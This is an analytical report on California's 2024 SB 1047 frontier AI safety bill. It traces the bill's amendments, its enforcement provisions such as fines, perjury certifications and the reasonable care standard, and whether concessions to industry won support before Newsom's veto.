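# Concessions to Industry in California's SB 1047 and Whether They Bought Support

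## The bill, its path through the Legislature, and what counts as winning support

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. It would have required companies training these models to plan and test for disasters such as a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it, which in California means that these advocacy groups worked from outside the Legislature to get it passed. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

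Wiener amended the bill repeatedly as it moved through the Legislature, partly in response to complaints from the AI industry. How much the amendments weakened the bill is a separate question from whether they won support, because a major concession can win no supporters, and an opponent can stop objecting after a minor one.

### What the bill would have required

The bill imposed duties on developers of "covered models". Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing power) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, could also produce a covered model. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of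 more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its legal developer. From 2027 a state agency could have raised or lowered the computing thresholds, but not the dollar thresholds, which were adjusted for inflation.

"Critical harm" named the outcomes that the bill aimed to prevent:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
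- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

The definition put no number on "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing the model's risks throughout its life. The protocol had to set out protections, a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state Attorney General on request. The legal standard was "reasonable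 care", which in negligence law means what a reasonable person would do in the same situation. Until August 2024, the standard had been "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk.

Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep the test results, and put safeguards in place. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have protected employees who reported concerns to the state.

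A know-your-customer rule would have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The smallest cluster under this rule had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second, at which it would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, even if no harm had occurred.

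Few companies came near these thresholds. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an April staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, described 10^26 operations as "out of reach for all but a handful of entities". Its examples of frontier models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Wiener told the committee that the largest models to date had probably used about a tenth of that amount. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis, likewise treated covered models as not yet known to exist. The companies most likely to build them were divided over the bill. When it passed the Legislature, the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed Anthropic among the supporters and OpenAI and Meta among the opponents.

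### From introduction to veto

The bill went through ten amended versions in less than seven months. The dates below come from the legislative history on BillSponsor's bill-tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 20 March | Author's amendments before the first hearing | 1 |
| 8 April | Amendments from the Senate Judiciary hearing of 2 April | 2 |
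| 16 April | Author's amendments | 3 |
| 30 April | Author's amendments | 4 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee releases the bill from its suspense file, with amendments | 5 |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | |
| 5 June | Author's amendments in the Assembly | 6 |
| 20 June | Amendments from the Assembly privacy committee's hearing of 18 June | 7 |
| 3 July | Amendments from the Assembly Judiciary hearing of 2 July | 8 |
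| 7 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee places the bill on its suspense file | |
| 15 August | The committee releases it, with amendments | |
| 19 August | The text of those amendments enters the bill | 9 |
| 22 August | Amendments on the Assembly floor | 10 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill | |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor | |
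| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The most important step here is the suspense file, a list where an appropriations committee places costly bills to decide on later in a batch. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Outcomes* (2023), from the previous year's hearing, gives only a verdict for each bill: do pass, do pass as amended, or hold in committee. A bill's author who faces a hold has a strong reason to accept amendments, regardless of what any company thinks of them. The largest concessions in SB 1047 came at this stage.

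Not every amendment to the bill was a concession to industry. In June the Assembly privacy committee made outside audits compulsory and abolished an exemption for developers who certified their own models as harmless. Wiener accepted those changes at the hearing, according to the transcript on CalMatters Digital Democracy. *Types of bill amendments in the California Legislature*, published by Capitol Weekly, distinguishes author's, committee and floor amendments, but these categories are based on procedure, not on who wanted the change. The August changes went through as a committee's "do pass as amended", yet *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, credits them to Wiener after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin was senior policy counsel at one of the bill's sponsors, so he was well placed to know but had an interest in the bill.

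Those talks happened in private. KQED's *Tensions Rise as California Legislators Keep Bill Negotiations Behind Closed Doors* opens with a senator rebuking a colleague for violating Senate policy by discussing amendments in an open hearing. The Los Gatan reports that negotiated amendments usually carry no names. Linking a deletion to a company therefore requires a letter or public statement from someone involved.

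### How organisations take positions

Companies, unions and advocacy groups state their positions on a California bill in letters to its author and to the committees that hear it. These positions range roughly from outright opposition to unconditional support. An organisation that is "oppose unless amended" rejects the current text but names changes that would end its opposition. It usually promises to become neutral if those changes are made, which means it would neither oppose nor endorse the bill. An organisation that is "support if amended" goes further. It does not support the current text, but it will support the bill if the author makes the changes it names.

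The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of July 2024, preserved in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 1047*, lists positions on the bill six weeks before the August concessions. Google and the AI company Answer.AI were "oppose unless amended". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two other advocacy organisations were "support if amended". Meta was listed under a separate heading, "concerns", and OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed. More than a hundred others opposed the bill outright, most of them startups and trade associations. According to Wiener, the bill would have placed no new duties on the vast majority of AI startups, so a concession that eased the burden on developers of covered models might do nothing for most of the bill's declared opponents.

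Conditional positions make amending attractive. An "oppose unless amended" letter lists the changes that would end a group's opposition, and an author who makes them can hope to face one fewer opposing lobbyist at the next hearing. Amending can also help an author win over other legislators. On the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented it as a "light touch" bill that wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. That case is easier to make to a hesitant legislator when some of those companies have stopped objecting. Timing also favours early offers. Micheli (2024) notes in *Frequently Asked Questions about Legislative Author's Bill Amendments* that bill authors often submit their amendments before a committee hearing begins.

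Position letters are incomplete evidence of support because committees record them differently. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition and does not list "support if amended." The Senate's housing committee had the same practice, according to the California State Senate's *Position Letters* (2020). The Senate Human Services Committee records neither position, and analyses by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) list no positions at all. Under such rules, a company could move most of the way from opposition to support without the official analysis showing it.

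Recorded positions can also be out of date, because the Senate privacy committee assumes that an old position stands until the organisation sends a new letter. The Assembly's floor analysis of the 22 August version of SB 1047 quotes the same passage from an Encode Justice letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee had quoted in April. It also quotes the California Chamber of Commerce warning of "potential criminal liability", although the amendments of 19 August had already removed the perjury provision. The letters themselves are hard to obtain. Cai (2026) reported in *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options* that legislators rejected two bills that would have put them online.

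### Four things a concession might buy

The most valuable result is turning an opponent into a supporter. Good evidence of this would be two dated letters from the same organisation, one opposing the earlier text and one supporting the later text and citing the changes. A move from "support if amended" to support is also a gain, but a smaller one, because the organisation was already close to supporting the bill.

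An opponent may instead become neutral, which can be nearly as useful to a bill's author as support but is much harder to document. A letter withdrawing opposition would prove the change. A name's disappearance from a list of opponents proves little, because the organisation may have failed to update its letter. The Senate Human Services Committee warns that floor analyses omit positions that staff cannot verify.

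Some opponents remain formally opposed but fight less hard. The evidence for this has to come from their conduct, such as whether they still send witnesses, pay for advertising, organise open letters or ask the governor for a veto. Lobbying reports are of limited help because California companies file them quarterly and do not break spending down by bill. A single figure for July to September 2024 therefore covers the weeks before and after the August amendments.

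The last possibility is that concessions win over legislators and the governor, who may feel safer backing a bill whose author has visibly compromised, even if no opponent changes position. Statements by members who cite the amendments would be evidence of this, as would a veto message that engages with the amended text. The votes offer a little evidence too, because the Senate voted on both an early version of SB 1047, in May, and a late one, on 29 August. The full Assembly voted only on the final version.

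All of this evidence compares the bill before and after the amendments. Isolating their effect would require seeing how the same bill fared in the same weeks of August 2024 without them, which nobody can observe. The list of opponents shows how far a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Nine trade associations had registered opposition by the April hearing. By July, six amended versions later, the bill had more than a hundred opponents. The opposition probably grew because word of the bill spread, rather than because of the amendments. Y Combinator, the startup investor, for example, wrote to the Assembly on behalf of dozens of young companies.

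A company's stated position can understate or overstate the effect of the concessions. A company that still opposed the bill after August might have campaigned much harder against the July text, so the concessions may have weakened its opposition in a way that its letters don't show. A company that became more favourable might have done so without the concessions. Conditional letters are the best partial remedy, because in them an organisation states in advance what it would do if the bill's author made certain changes. But these letters are also bargaining documents, so a company can ask for more than it needs or for changes it expects the author to refuse.

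The veto doesn't settle whether the concessions won support. Without the amendments, the bill might have died on the suspense file on 15 August and never reached Newsom's desk. It might also have passed both houses and been vetoed anyway, in which case any support the concessions won made no difference to the outcome.

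## The changes made between March and July 2024

Wiener and four legislative committees produced eight amended versions of the bill between 20 March and 3 July 2024. Most of Wiener's changes narrowed the bill in response to complaints from industry and open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download and modify. The Assembly privacy committee tightened the bill in June, so the July text was looser than the spring version in some places and stricter in others.

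The amendments of 30 April and 16 May left the main definitions alone, so three versions are enough to follow the changes.

| Provision | 8 April | 5 June | 3 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly trained models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Same, but a state office resets the number of operations from 2027 |
| Exemption for models judged safe | Yes; developers must consider whether they qualify | Yes; optional | None |
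| Point at which a fine-tuner takes over responsibility | None | Over 25 percent of the original computing power | 3 × 10^25 operations |
| What a developer must be able to shut down | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Those held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, except under open licences | The model, its training, and derivatives the developer controls |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Where appropriate | Every year from 2028 |
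| Certifications under penalty of perjury | Pre-training only | Pre-training, post-training and annual | Compliance certifications |

### The exemption for models judged safe

Early versions let a developer escape most of the bill's duties by judging its own model harmless. The California Legislature's text of 8 April called this judgement a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, meaning the power to enable a catastrophe such as a mass-casualty weapon. Every developer of a covered model had to consider before training whether it could make this determination. A developer that made one at that stage had to certify its reasons to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false certification would have been a crime. The Division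 was a proposed state office that would have reviewed such documents, issued guidance and advised the Attorney General.

A developer could qualify for an exemption before training if the planned model would do worse than an existing model on all relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The existing model had to clearly lack hazardous capabilities or already have an exemption. According to *thoughts on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, only organisations training the most powerful models would have had to argue for an exemption from scratch.

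On 16 April Wiener renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it voluntary. The California Legislature's amended text replaced "shall determine" with "may determine". The same amendments put two more certifications under penalty of perjury, one due after training and the other every year. On 5 June he lowered the standard of proof so that a developer had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, and a new definition made clear that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

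### Changes that answered complaints

In April the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. The second test would have kept powerful models covered as training became more efficient. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody could say what the definition meant in practice, and the committee's staff agreed that it was unclear. The legislation-tracking firm MultiState reported in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* that critics also feared the definition would eventually cover smaller developers.

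Wiener deleted the performance test on 5 June and added a requirement that the computing power cost more than $100 million, according to the California Legislature's text of that date. This was a substantial concession, because computing power tends to get cheaper. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the bill would no longer have covered a model of that size, however capable it was. According to MultiState, supporters of regulation complained that the limit watered down the bill's intent and shortened its useful life.

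The fine-tuning thresholds determined who was responsible for a model after someone else had retrained it. In April, the original developer had duties concerning every modified copy. The June text shifted responsibility to any firm that fine-tuned a model using more than 25 percent of the computing power originally used to train it. Two weeks later, the Assembly privacy committee replaced that share with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two thresholds are similar (2.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25). For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the fixed threshold is only 3 percent of the original computing power, so the new rule relieved the makers of the largest models of responsibility after much less fine-tuning.

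Staff of the Assembly privacy committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety even up to that point. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 samples, which staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. Someone could therefore alter a model's behaviour while its original developer remained fully responsible for it.

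Open-source developers objected most to the "full shutdown" requirement. The April definition covered all copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person", but a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. In June Wiener limited the requirement to copies held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, and exempted models released under licences that anyone could accept without negotiation. The Chamber called this exemption hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The Assembly privacy committee quoted that criticism and then wrote a simpler rule that required a developer to be able to stop the training, the model itself, and any derivatives under its own control.

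Wiener and the committee also loosened the bill's guidance requirement. The spring text required developers to follow all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices, standards from standard-setting bodies, and practices recognised by academic and nonprofit experts. The Chamber's coalition objected that nobody knew what would count. Wiener cut the standards bodies and outside experts from the definition on 16 April, and in June the committee reduced the duty to "considering" relevant guidance. The June amendments also removed a ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but kept the ban on using or releasing such a model commercially or publicly.

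The Assembly Judiciary hearing led to a final round of changes. In the California Legislature's text of 3 July, damage from a cyberattack counted as a critical harm only if the model had given precise instructions for the attack. The new definition also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model had materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm.

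### Changes that tightened the bill

The June amendments in the Assembly privacy committee also made the bill stricter, mainly by removing the limited duty exemption. Every developer of a covered model, even one confident that its model was harmless, would now have to write a safety and security protocol and assess the model's risks.

The committee also made an optional audit scheme compulsory. From 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The bill's supporters had asked for this change. In April the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, urged that companies "should not be grading their own homework". The July amendments dropped the state accreditation and the certificate before release but kept an annual independent audit.

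Another amendment closed a loophole in the definition of a derivative model. The earlier text counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative and exempted derivatives from most of the bill's duties, so a company could have trained a model, copied it onto other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee made developers responsible for both the original and its derivatives. It also replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a prohibition, because staff thought "refrain" might only require developers to try not to release them.

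The Frontier Model Division would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027. Staff argued that the threshold could turn out to be too high or too low, because models trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might become dangerous as training methods improved, while models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The committee added a five-member board to supervise the Division, with one seat each for industry, academia and the open-source community.

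### The catch-22 objection

The Chamber's coalition made the same objection in April and in June, before and after an amendment. In April it argued that a developer could not know whether a model was safe without training it, but could not train it without first making a positive safety determination. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models at all.

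The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff answered that the Chamber had misread the bill. A developer had to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination, and staff expected most developers to find they could not. Those developers could still train the model if they first put security protections, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place. The bill's text supports this reading because it lists separate duties for developers who train without a positive safety determination. The bill barred training only where an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. Three days after the hearing, CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, still described the bill as requiring a positive safety determination before training.

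Wiener's amendment of 16 April made the exemption optional, which should have ended the argument that it could stop anyone from training a model. In June the Chamber nevertheless repeated the argument almost word for word, replacing the old term with "limited duty exemption". The Chamber had updated its letter, since the June version referred to "reasonable assurance", which became the test for the exemption only on 5 June.

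This time the Assembly privacy committee, which was hearing the bill, sided with the Chamber. Its staff called the arrangement confusing and quoted the letter to explain why the arrangement put developers in an impossible position. They added their own argument that, because the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them. The committee's solution was to remove the exemption, which the Chamber had complained was impossible to obtain, so the Chamber's members were left without one.

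### Whether the concessions came too late

Some critics of the bill have blamed timing. Brian Chau argued in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the August changes "should have come in April". He thought Wiener had deliberately held back basic corrections so that he could reset the public story about the bill late in the session, much as a company builds momentum around a product launch. Anthropic complained more mildly that proponents had been late to address the bill's collateral burdens.

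Chau gives no direct evidence of Wiener's motives, and there is a simpler explanation for the delay. The two Senate policy committees that heard the bill approved it 9–0 and 11–0, according to BillSponsor, so Wiener had little need to offer more in the spring. In June he publicly committed to reworking the enforcement provisions with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, so he was open about further changes to come.

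Chau's complaint about timing is strongest on criminal liability, where he thought the August changes had improved the bill most. In April, Wiener had moved away from the opponents' position by putting more certifications under penalty of perjury, and the perjury provision was still in the July text. The Chamber's June letter listed potential criminal liability among its objections. If Wiener had dropped the provision in April, the opponents would have lost one of their most alarming arguments before most of them had joined the campaign.

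The response to the earlier concessions gives little reason to think that making concessions sooner would have won over the organised opposition. By the hearing on 18 June, Wiener had added the cost threshold, relaxed the standard of proof and begun to narrow the shutdown requirement. All nine associations that had opposed the bill in April were still listed as opponents, and ten more had joined them. The software trade group BSA and California Life Sciences held the position "oppose unless amended". The new opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members were unlikely to train a $100 million AI model, so a narrower definition of covered models offered them little.

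The opponents had less than two weeks to react to the June amendments, so some of the listed positions may have been out of date. The Chamber's letter is better evidence because the Chamber had clearly read the new text. It acknowledged that "recent amendments take important steps" on open-source concerns but still opposed the bill.

The coalition also had some objections that no amendment could have met, whenever it was made. The Chamber held that AI safety was a matter for the federal government, and that the law should regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Chau's main objection was of the same kind. He wrote that after the August amendments the bill still punished AI research instead of bad actors, so by his own account the same changes in April would not have won his support.

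## The August 2024 amendments, provision by provision

The July text still had the features that opponents attacked most: a new state office, certifications under penalty of perjury, and large fines for breaches that had hurt nobody. Wiener dropped all three on 15 August, when the bill came off the Assembly's suspense file. The enforcement rules in the 22 August version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) later reached the governor unchanged.

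Calvin's overview gives reasons for most of the announced changes. Comparing the 3 July and 22 August texts shows other changes that the overview omits. Some made the bill stricter, and one cut the maximum fines for cloud companies to a small fraction of their July level.

### The Frontier Model Division

Under the California Legislature's text of 3 July, the Attorney General would enforce the safety duties. The Frontier Model Division would advise and could not sue anyone.

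The August amendments removed the Division from the bill. Developers would now send their documents to the Attorney General, and the existing Government Operations Agency would take on some of the remaining work. The amendments dropped most of the Division's responsibilities but kept the three that Calvin names as the most important: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and setting rules for auditors.

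| Division's task on 3 July | What became of it by 22 August |
|---|---|
| Update the computing thresholds every year from 2027 | Government Operations Agency |
| Issue safety guidance | Government Operations Agency, consistent with federal guidance |
| Issue guidance on audits | Government Operations Agency, as binding regulations |
| Receive protocols, certifications, audits and incident reports | Attorney General |
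| Publish summaries of developers' certifications | Dropped, but developers must publish redacted protocols and audit reports |
| Publish anonymised incident reports | Dropped |
| Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | Dropped |
| Advise on AI events that might justify a state of emergency | Dropped |
| Consult an advisory committee on open-source AI | Dropped |
| Propose model jury instructions | Dropped, but the bill lists factors for judging reasonable care |
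| Charge fees to cover its costs | Dropped |

The advisory role was probably the most serious loss. The Attorney General's lawyers would have had to understand a developer's tests to decide whether it had tested a model properly. The July text gave them a specialist office to consult, but under the August text they would have had to find their own experts. The public also lost the requirement that incident reports be published, even anonymously.

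Other losses mattered less, because the Division's emergency guidance could not have changed the governor's powers and the state's Judicial Council could have rejected the jury instructions the Division proposed.

Wiener defended the abolition by saying that enforcement had always been the job of the Attorney General's office, so the state could still hold bad actors to account. He was right that the Attorney General would have kept the power to sue, but the office would have had less help deciding when to use it.

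The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the Division, and expanded it from five members to nine. The new seats were for experts on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, compared with three of the original five. The amendments also required the board to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance before they could take effect.

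The California Legislature also added a conflict-of-interest rule. In July, the bill did not stop board members from owning shares in companies the board oversaw. By 22 August, it barred members from having a financial interest in a regulated company, so the seat reserved for the AI industry could not have gone to an employee with a stake in a developer of covered models.

### From perjury to a statement of compliance

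The July text required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they had met the bill's safety duties. Certification was due within 30 days of a model's first release and every year while it remained in use. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the annual certification. The Legislature's lawyers wrote in their digest of the bill that the certification requirement would expand the scope of the crime of perjury.

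Opponents had warned of criminal liability, and the dispute was over who would be at risk. California's Penal Code defines perjury as wilfully stating as true something material that one knows to be false, and the punishment is two to four years in prison. An executive who certified compliance in good faith but was wrong would not have committed perjury. Wiener said that opponents had misrepresented the provision, and the Penal Code supports him on honest mistakes.

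The opponents had a better case about executives who signed without checking. The Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. The bill's duties were also open-ended. One was to implement "other reasonable measures" against unreasonable risks, and competent engineers could disagree about whether a company had done so.

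Under the July text, the annual certification had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance and assess the risk that the company's protocol might not be enough. An officer who disclosed real doubts would have been hard to prosecute, though one who gave a flat assurance without investigating would have faced more risk.

The August amendments replaced the certification with a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General. The same officer had to sign it, and most of its contents were unchanged. According to Calvin, the bill now created no new criminal liability, and existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would apply.

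Wiener said the change replaced criminal penalties with civil ones, but the bill's text contains no separate civil penalty for a false statement of compliance. The main penalty clause covers only violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, so a company that the Attorney General caught lying in its annual statement before anyone was hurt would usually have owed no fine under that clause. The concession was therefore larger than Wiener's description suggests. It also removed the bill's only sanction against the individual executive who signed the statement.

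### Fines and court orders

The amendments made fines harder to obtain and injunctions easier.

Under the 3 July version of the bill, any breach of the safety duties from 2026 could lead to a fine, whether the developer had missed an annual review or released a dangerous model. Under the 22 August version, the Attorney General could seek a fine from a developer only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Calvin attributes this change to stakeholders' concerns about premature enforcement.

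That condition was far easier to meet than "critical harm", because one injury or any amount of property damage was enough. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, incorrectly summarised the amended bill as allowing fines when a violation caused or materially enabled critical harms. The Attorney General had to link the harm to the violation, so a late report to the state would not have made a developer liable for an unrelated accident.

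The July text also let a court order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August text removed that condition, so the Attorney General could seek an injunction before anyone was in immediate danger. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, mistakenly reported that the state could now seek an injunction only after an event.

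It is hard to say how much the wider power to seek injunctions mattered. Calvin points out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls "high but reachable". A company's failure to run its tests for biological weapons might well have met that bar, but late paperwork almost certainly would not have. The August amendments also removed the references to shutdown and deletion as possible orders, though a court could still grant any relief it considered appropriate.

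An injunction is also a weaker deterrent than a fine, because it makes a company comply from then on but doesn't punish the earlier breach. A company that expected only an order to follow the rules would have had less reason to follow them beforehand.

Cloud companies gained more than developers, although the overview doesn't mention it. The July bill applied the same percentage fines to companies that broke the know-your-customer rule. Read literally, it could have fined a cloud company $10 million for failing to check a customer training a $100 million model. By 22 August, the maximum fine for a first violation was $50,000, or 99.5 percent less in that example. Later violations could bring fines of up to $100,000 each, capped at $10 million for a group of related violations. The state would not have had to show harm to collect these smaller fines.

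### A worked example

Suppose a company uses $100 million of computing power to train a model, and its protocol requires biological-weapons tests before release. In 2026 the company releases the model without running the tests, and nobody is hurt.

The company has broken the law under either text, because both required developers to implement their protocols as written. Both also based the fine on the same amount: the cost, at average market prices for cloud computing, of the computing power used to train the model. Salaries and data don't count, and a discount from the cloud provider makes no difference. The base here is therefore $100 million. (Strictly, a covered model had to cost more than $100 million, so this is the bottom of the range.)

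| Violation in 2026 or later | Maximum fine, 3 July | Maximum fine, 22 August |
|---|---|---|
| First, with no harm or imminent threat | $10 million | $0 |
| Each later one, with no harm or imminent threat | $30 million | $0 |
| First, causing harm or an imminent threat | $10 million | $10 million |
| Each later one, causing harm or an imminent threat | $30 million | $30 million |

Neither text capped a developer's total fines. Three harmless breaches could have cost this company $70 million under the July text but would have cost it nothing under the August text. Neither text imposed fines for violations before 2026.

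Under the August version, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the company to run the missing tests and pay the state's legal fees. The state could also have sought the $10 million fine by arguing that releasing an untested model was itself an imminent threat to public safety. But it would have needed evidence that the model was dangerous, and the company had skipped the tests that might have provided it.

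### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The July version of the bill required a safety and security protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to specify test results that would be sufficient to provide that assurance. The August version required the protocol to set out measures that would satisfy the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. It also had to include a procedure for testing, with reasonable care, whether a model posed that risk.

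Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. An injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused the injury. California already had a general rule of this kind in its Civil Code, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis cited the section, which covers injuries that result from a "want of ordinary care".

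One common way to judge whether someone took reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a $2 million test would reduce the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point. The test would prevent $5 million of expected damage, so skipping it looks careless. If it reduced the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would prevent $500,000 of expected damage, and a company could reasonably skip it. This comparison is hard to make for frontier AI because nobody has reliable figures for the probability of a catastrophe.

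The amended bill gave courts four factors to consider, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks of critical harm.

There is a good case that the new standard narrowed developers' obligations. It replaced reasonable assurance, which concerns what a developer can show about a model, with reasonable care, which concerns how the developer behaved. A company might be unable to tell whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon because no good test exists. Under the July text, that company would have struggled to name a test result that gave reasonable assurance, and so to write a valid protocol. Under the August text, it could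 have argued that running the best available tests and adding strong safeguards was enough.

Calvin's explanation supports this reading. He writes that the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm, which implies that the old wording might have demanded too much. In financial auditing, "reasonable assurance" means a high but not absolute level of confidence. The comparison with other developers could have lowered the standard further. If every leading company tested its models poorly, each could have pointed to the others in its defence, although a court would not have had to accept that.

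The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" arguably did little to narrow developers' duty, because the July definition already stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Both versions also applied to unreasonable risks, so a court would have had to make much the same judgement about how much danger was acceptable.

The July text's plan for jury instructions is stronger evidence of continuity. It would have required the Frontier Model Division to propose instructions on the quality of a developer's protocol, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had worked on risk. Three of the four August factors closely match these. Jurors might have heard very similar questions under either standard, although the August factors were in the bill itself and the July instructions were only to be proposed.

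Both the July and August texts barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however carefully the developer had behaved. The July ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, but the August amendments changed this to "will cause or materially enable." The new wording helped developers who relied on safeguards, because a model capable of causing critical harm may still be unlikely to do so with good protections in place.

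The change of standard looks like a modest narrowing. It would have mattered most where tests could not show whether a model was safe. That gap was serious because the bill covered models more powerful than any yet built, and good tests for their dangers might not have existed.

### Smaller concessions

The August text added a $10 million cost floor to the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

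The $10 million floor would have made little difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the floor would start to matter only once computing prices fell by two-thirds. Its main value was as a guarantee to small open-source developers. Under the July text, the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the number of operations until the rule reached them. The August text gave that power to the Government Operations Agency but did not let it change the floor.

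The amendment also seems to contain a drafting mistake. The California Legislature added the same $10 million condition to the definition of a "covered model derivative", the category for modified copies that remain partly the original developer's responsibility. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor, in most cases, a derivative. Nothing in the sponsors' overview suggests they wanted this gap, and Consumer Watchdog understood the original developer to remain responsible. A court might have agreed, but a developer could have argued from the literal wording that it was not responsible.

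The amendments also changed when developers had to specify their tests. The July text required a protocol, before training, that identified specific tests and described the procedure in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. The August text required only a general testing procedure before training. Developers then had to record the actual tests and results before putting the model to use, again in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Calvin explains that testing can be iterative, so a company might not know in advance which tests it would need. The change is sensible, although it gave developers more freedom to choose their tests after seeing how the model behaved.

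Wiener also dropped the July text's requirement that developers and large cloud companies publish uniform price schedules. According to Calvin, both startups and larger companies had objected to its unintended consequences. The requirement had little to do with catastrophes, so removing it made business easier for the companies without weakening the safety rules.

The remaining concessions were narrower:

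- The bill no longer applied where its safety duties strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract.
- Contractors no longer needed their own whistleblowing systems, because their staff could use the developer's.
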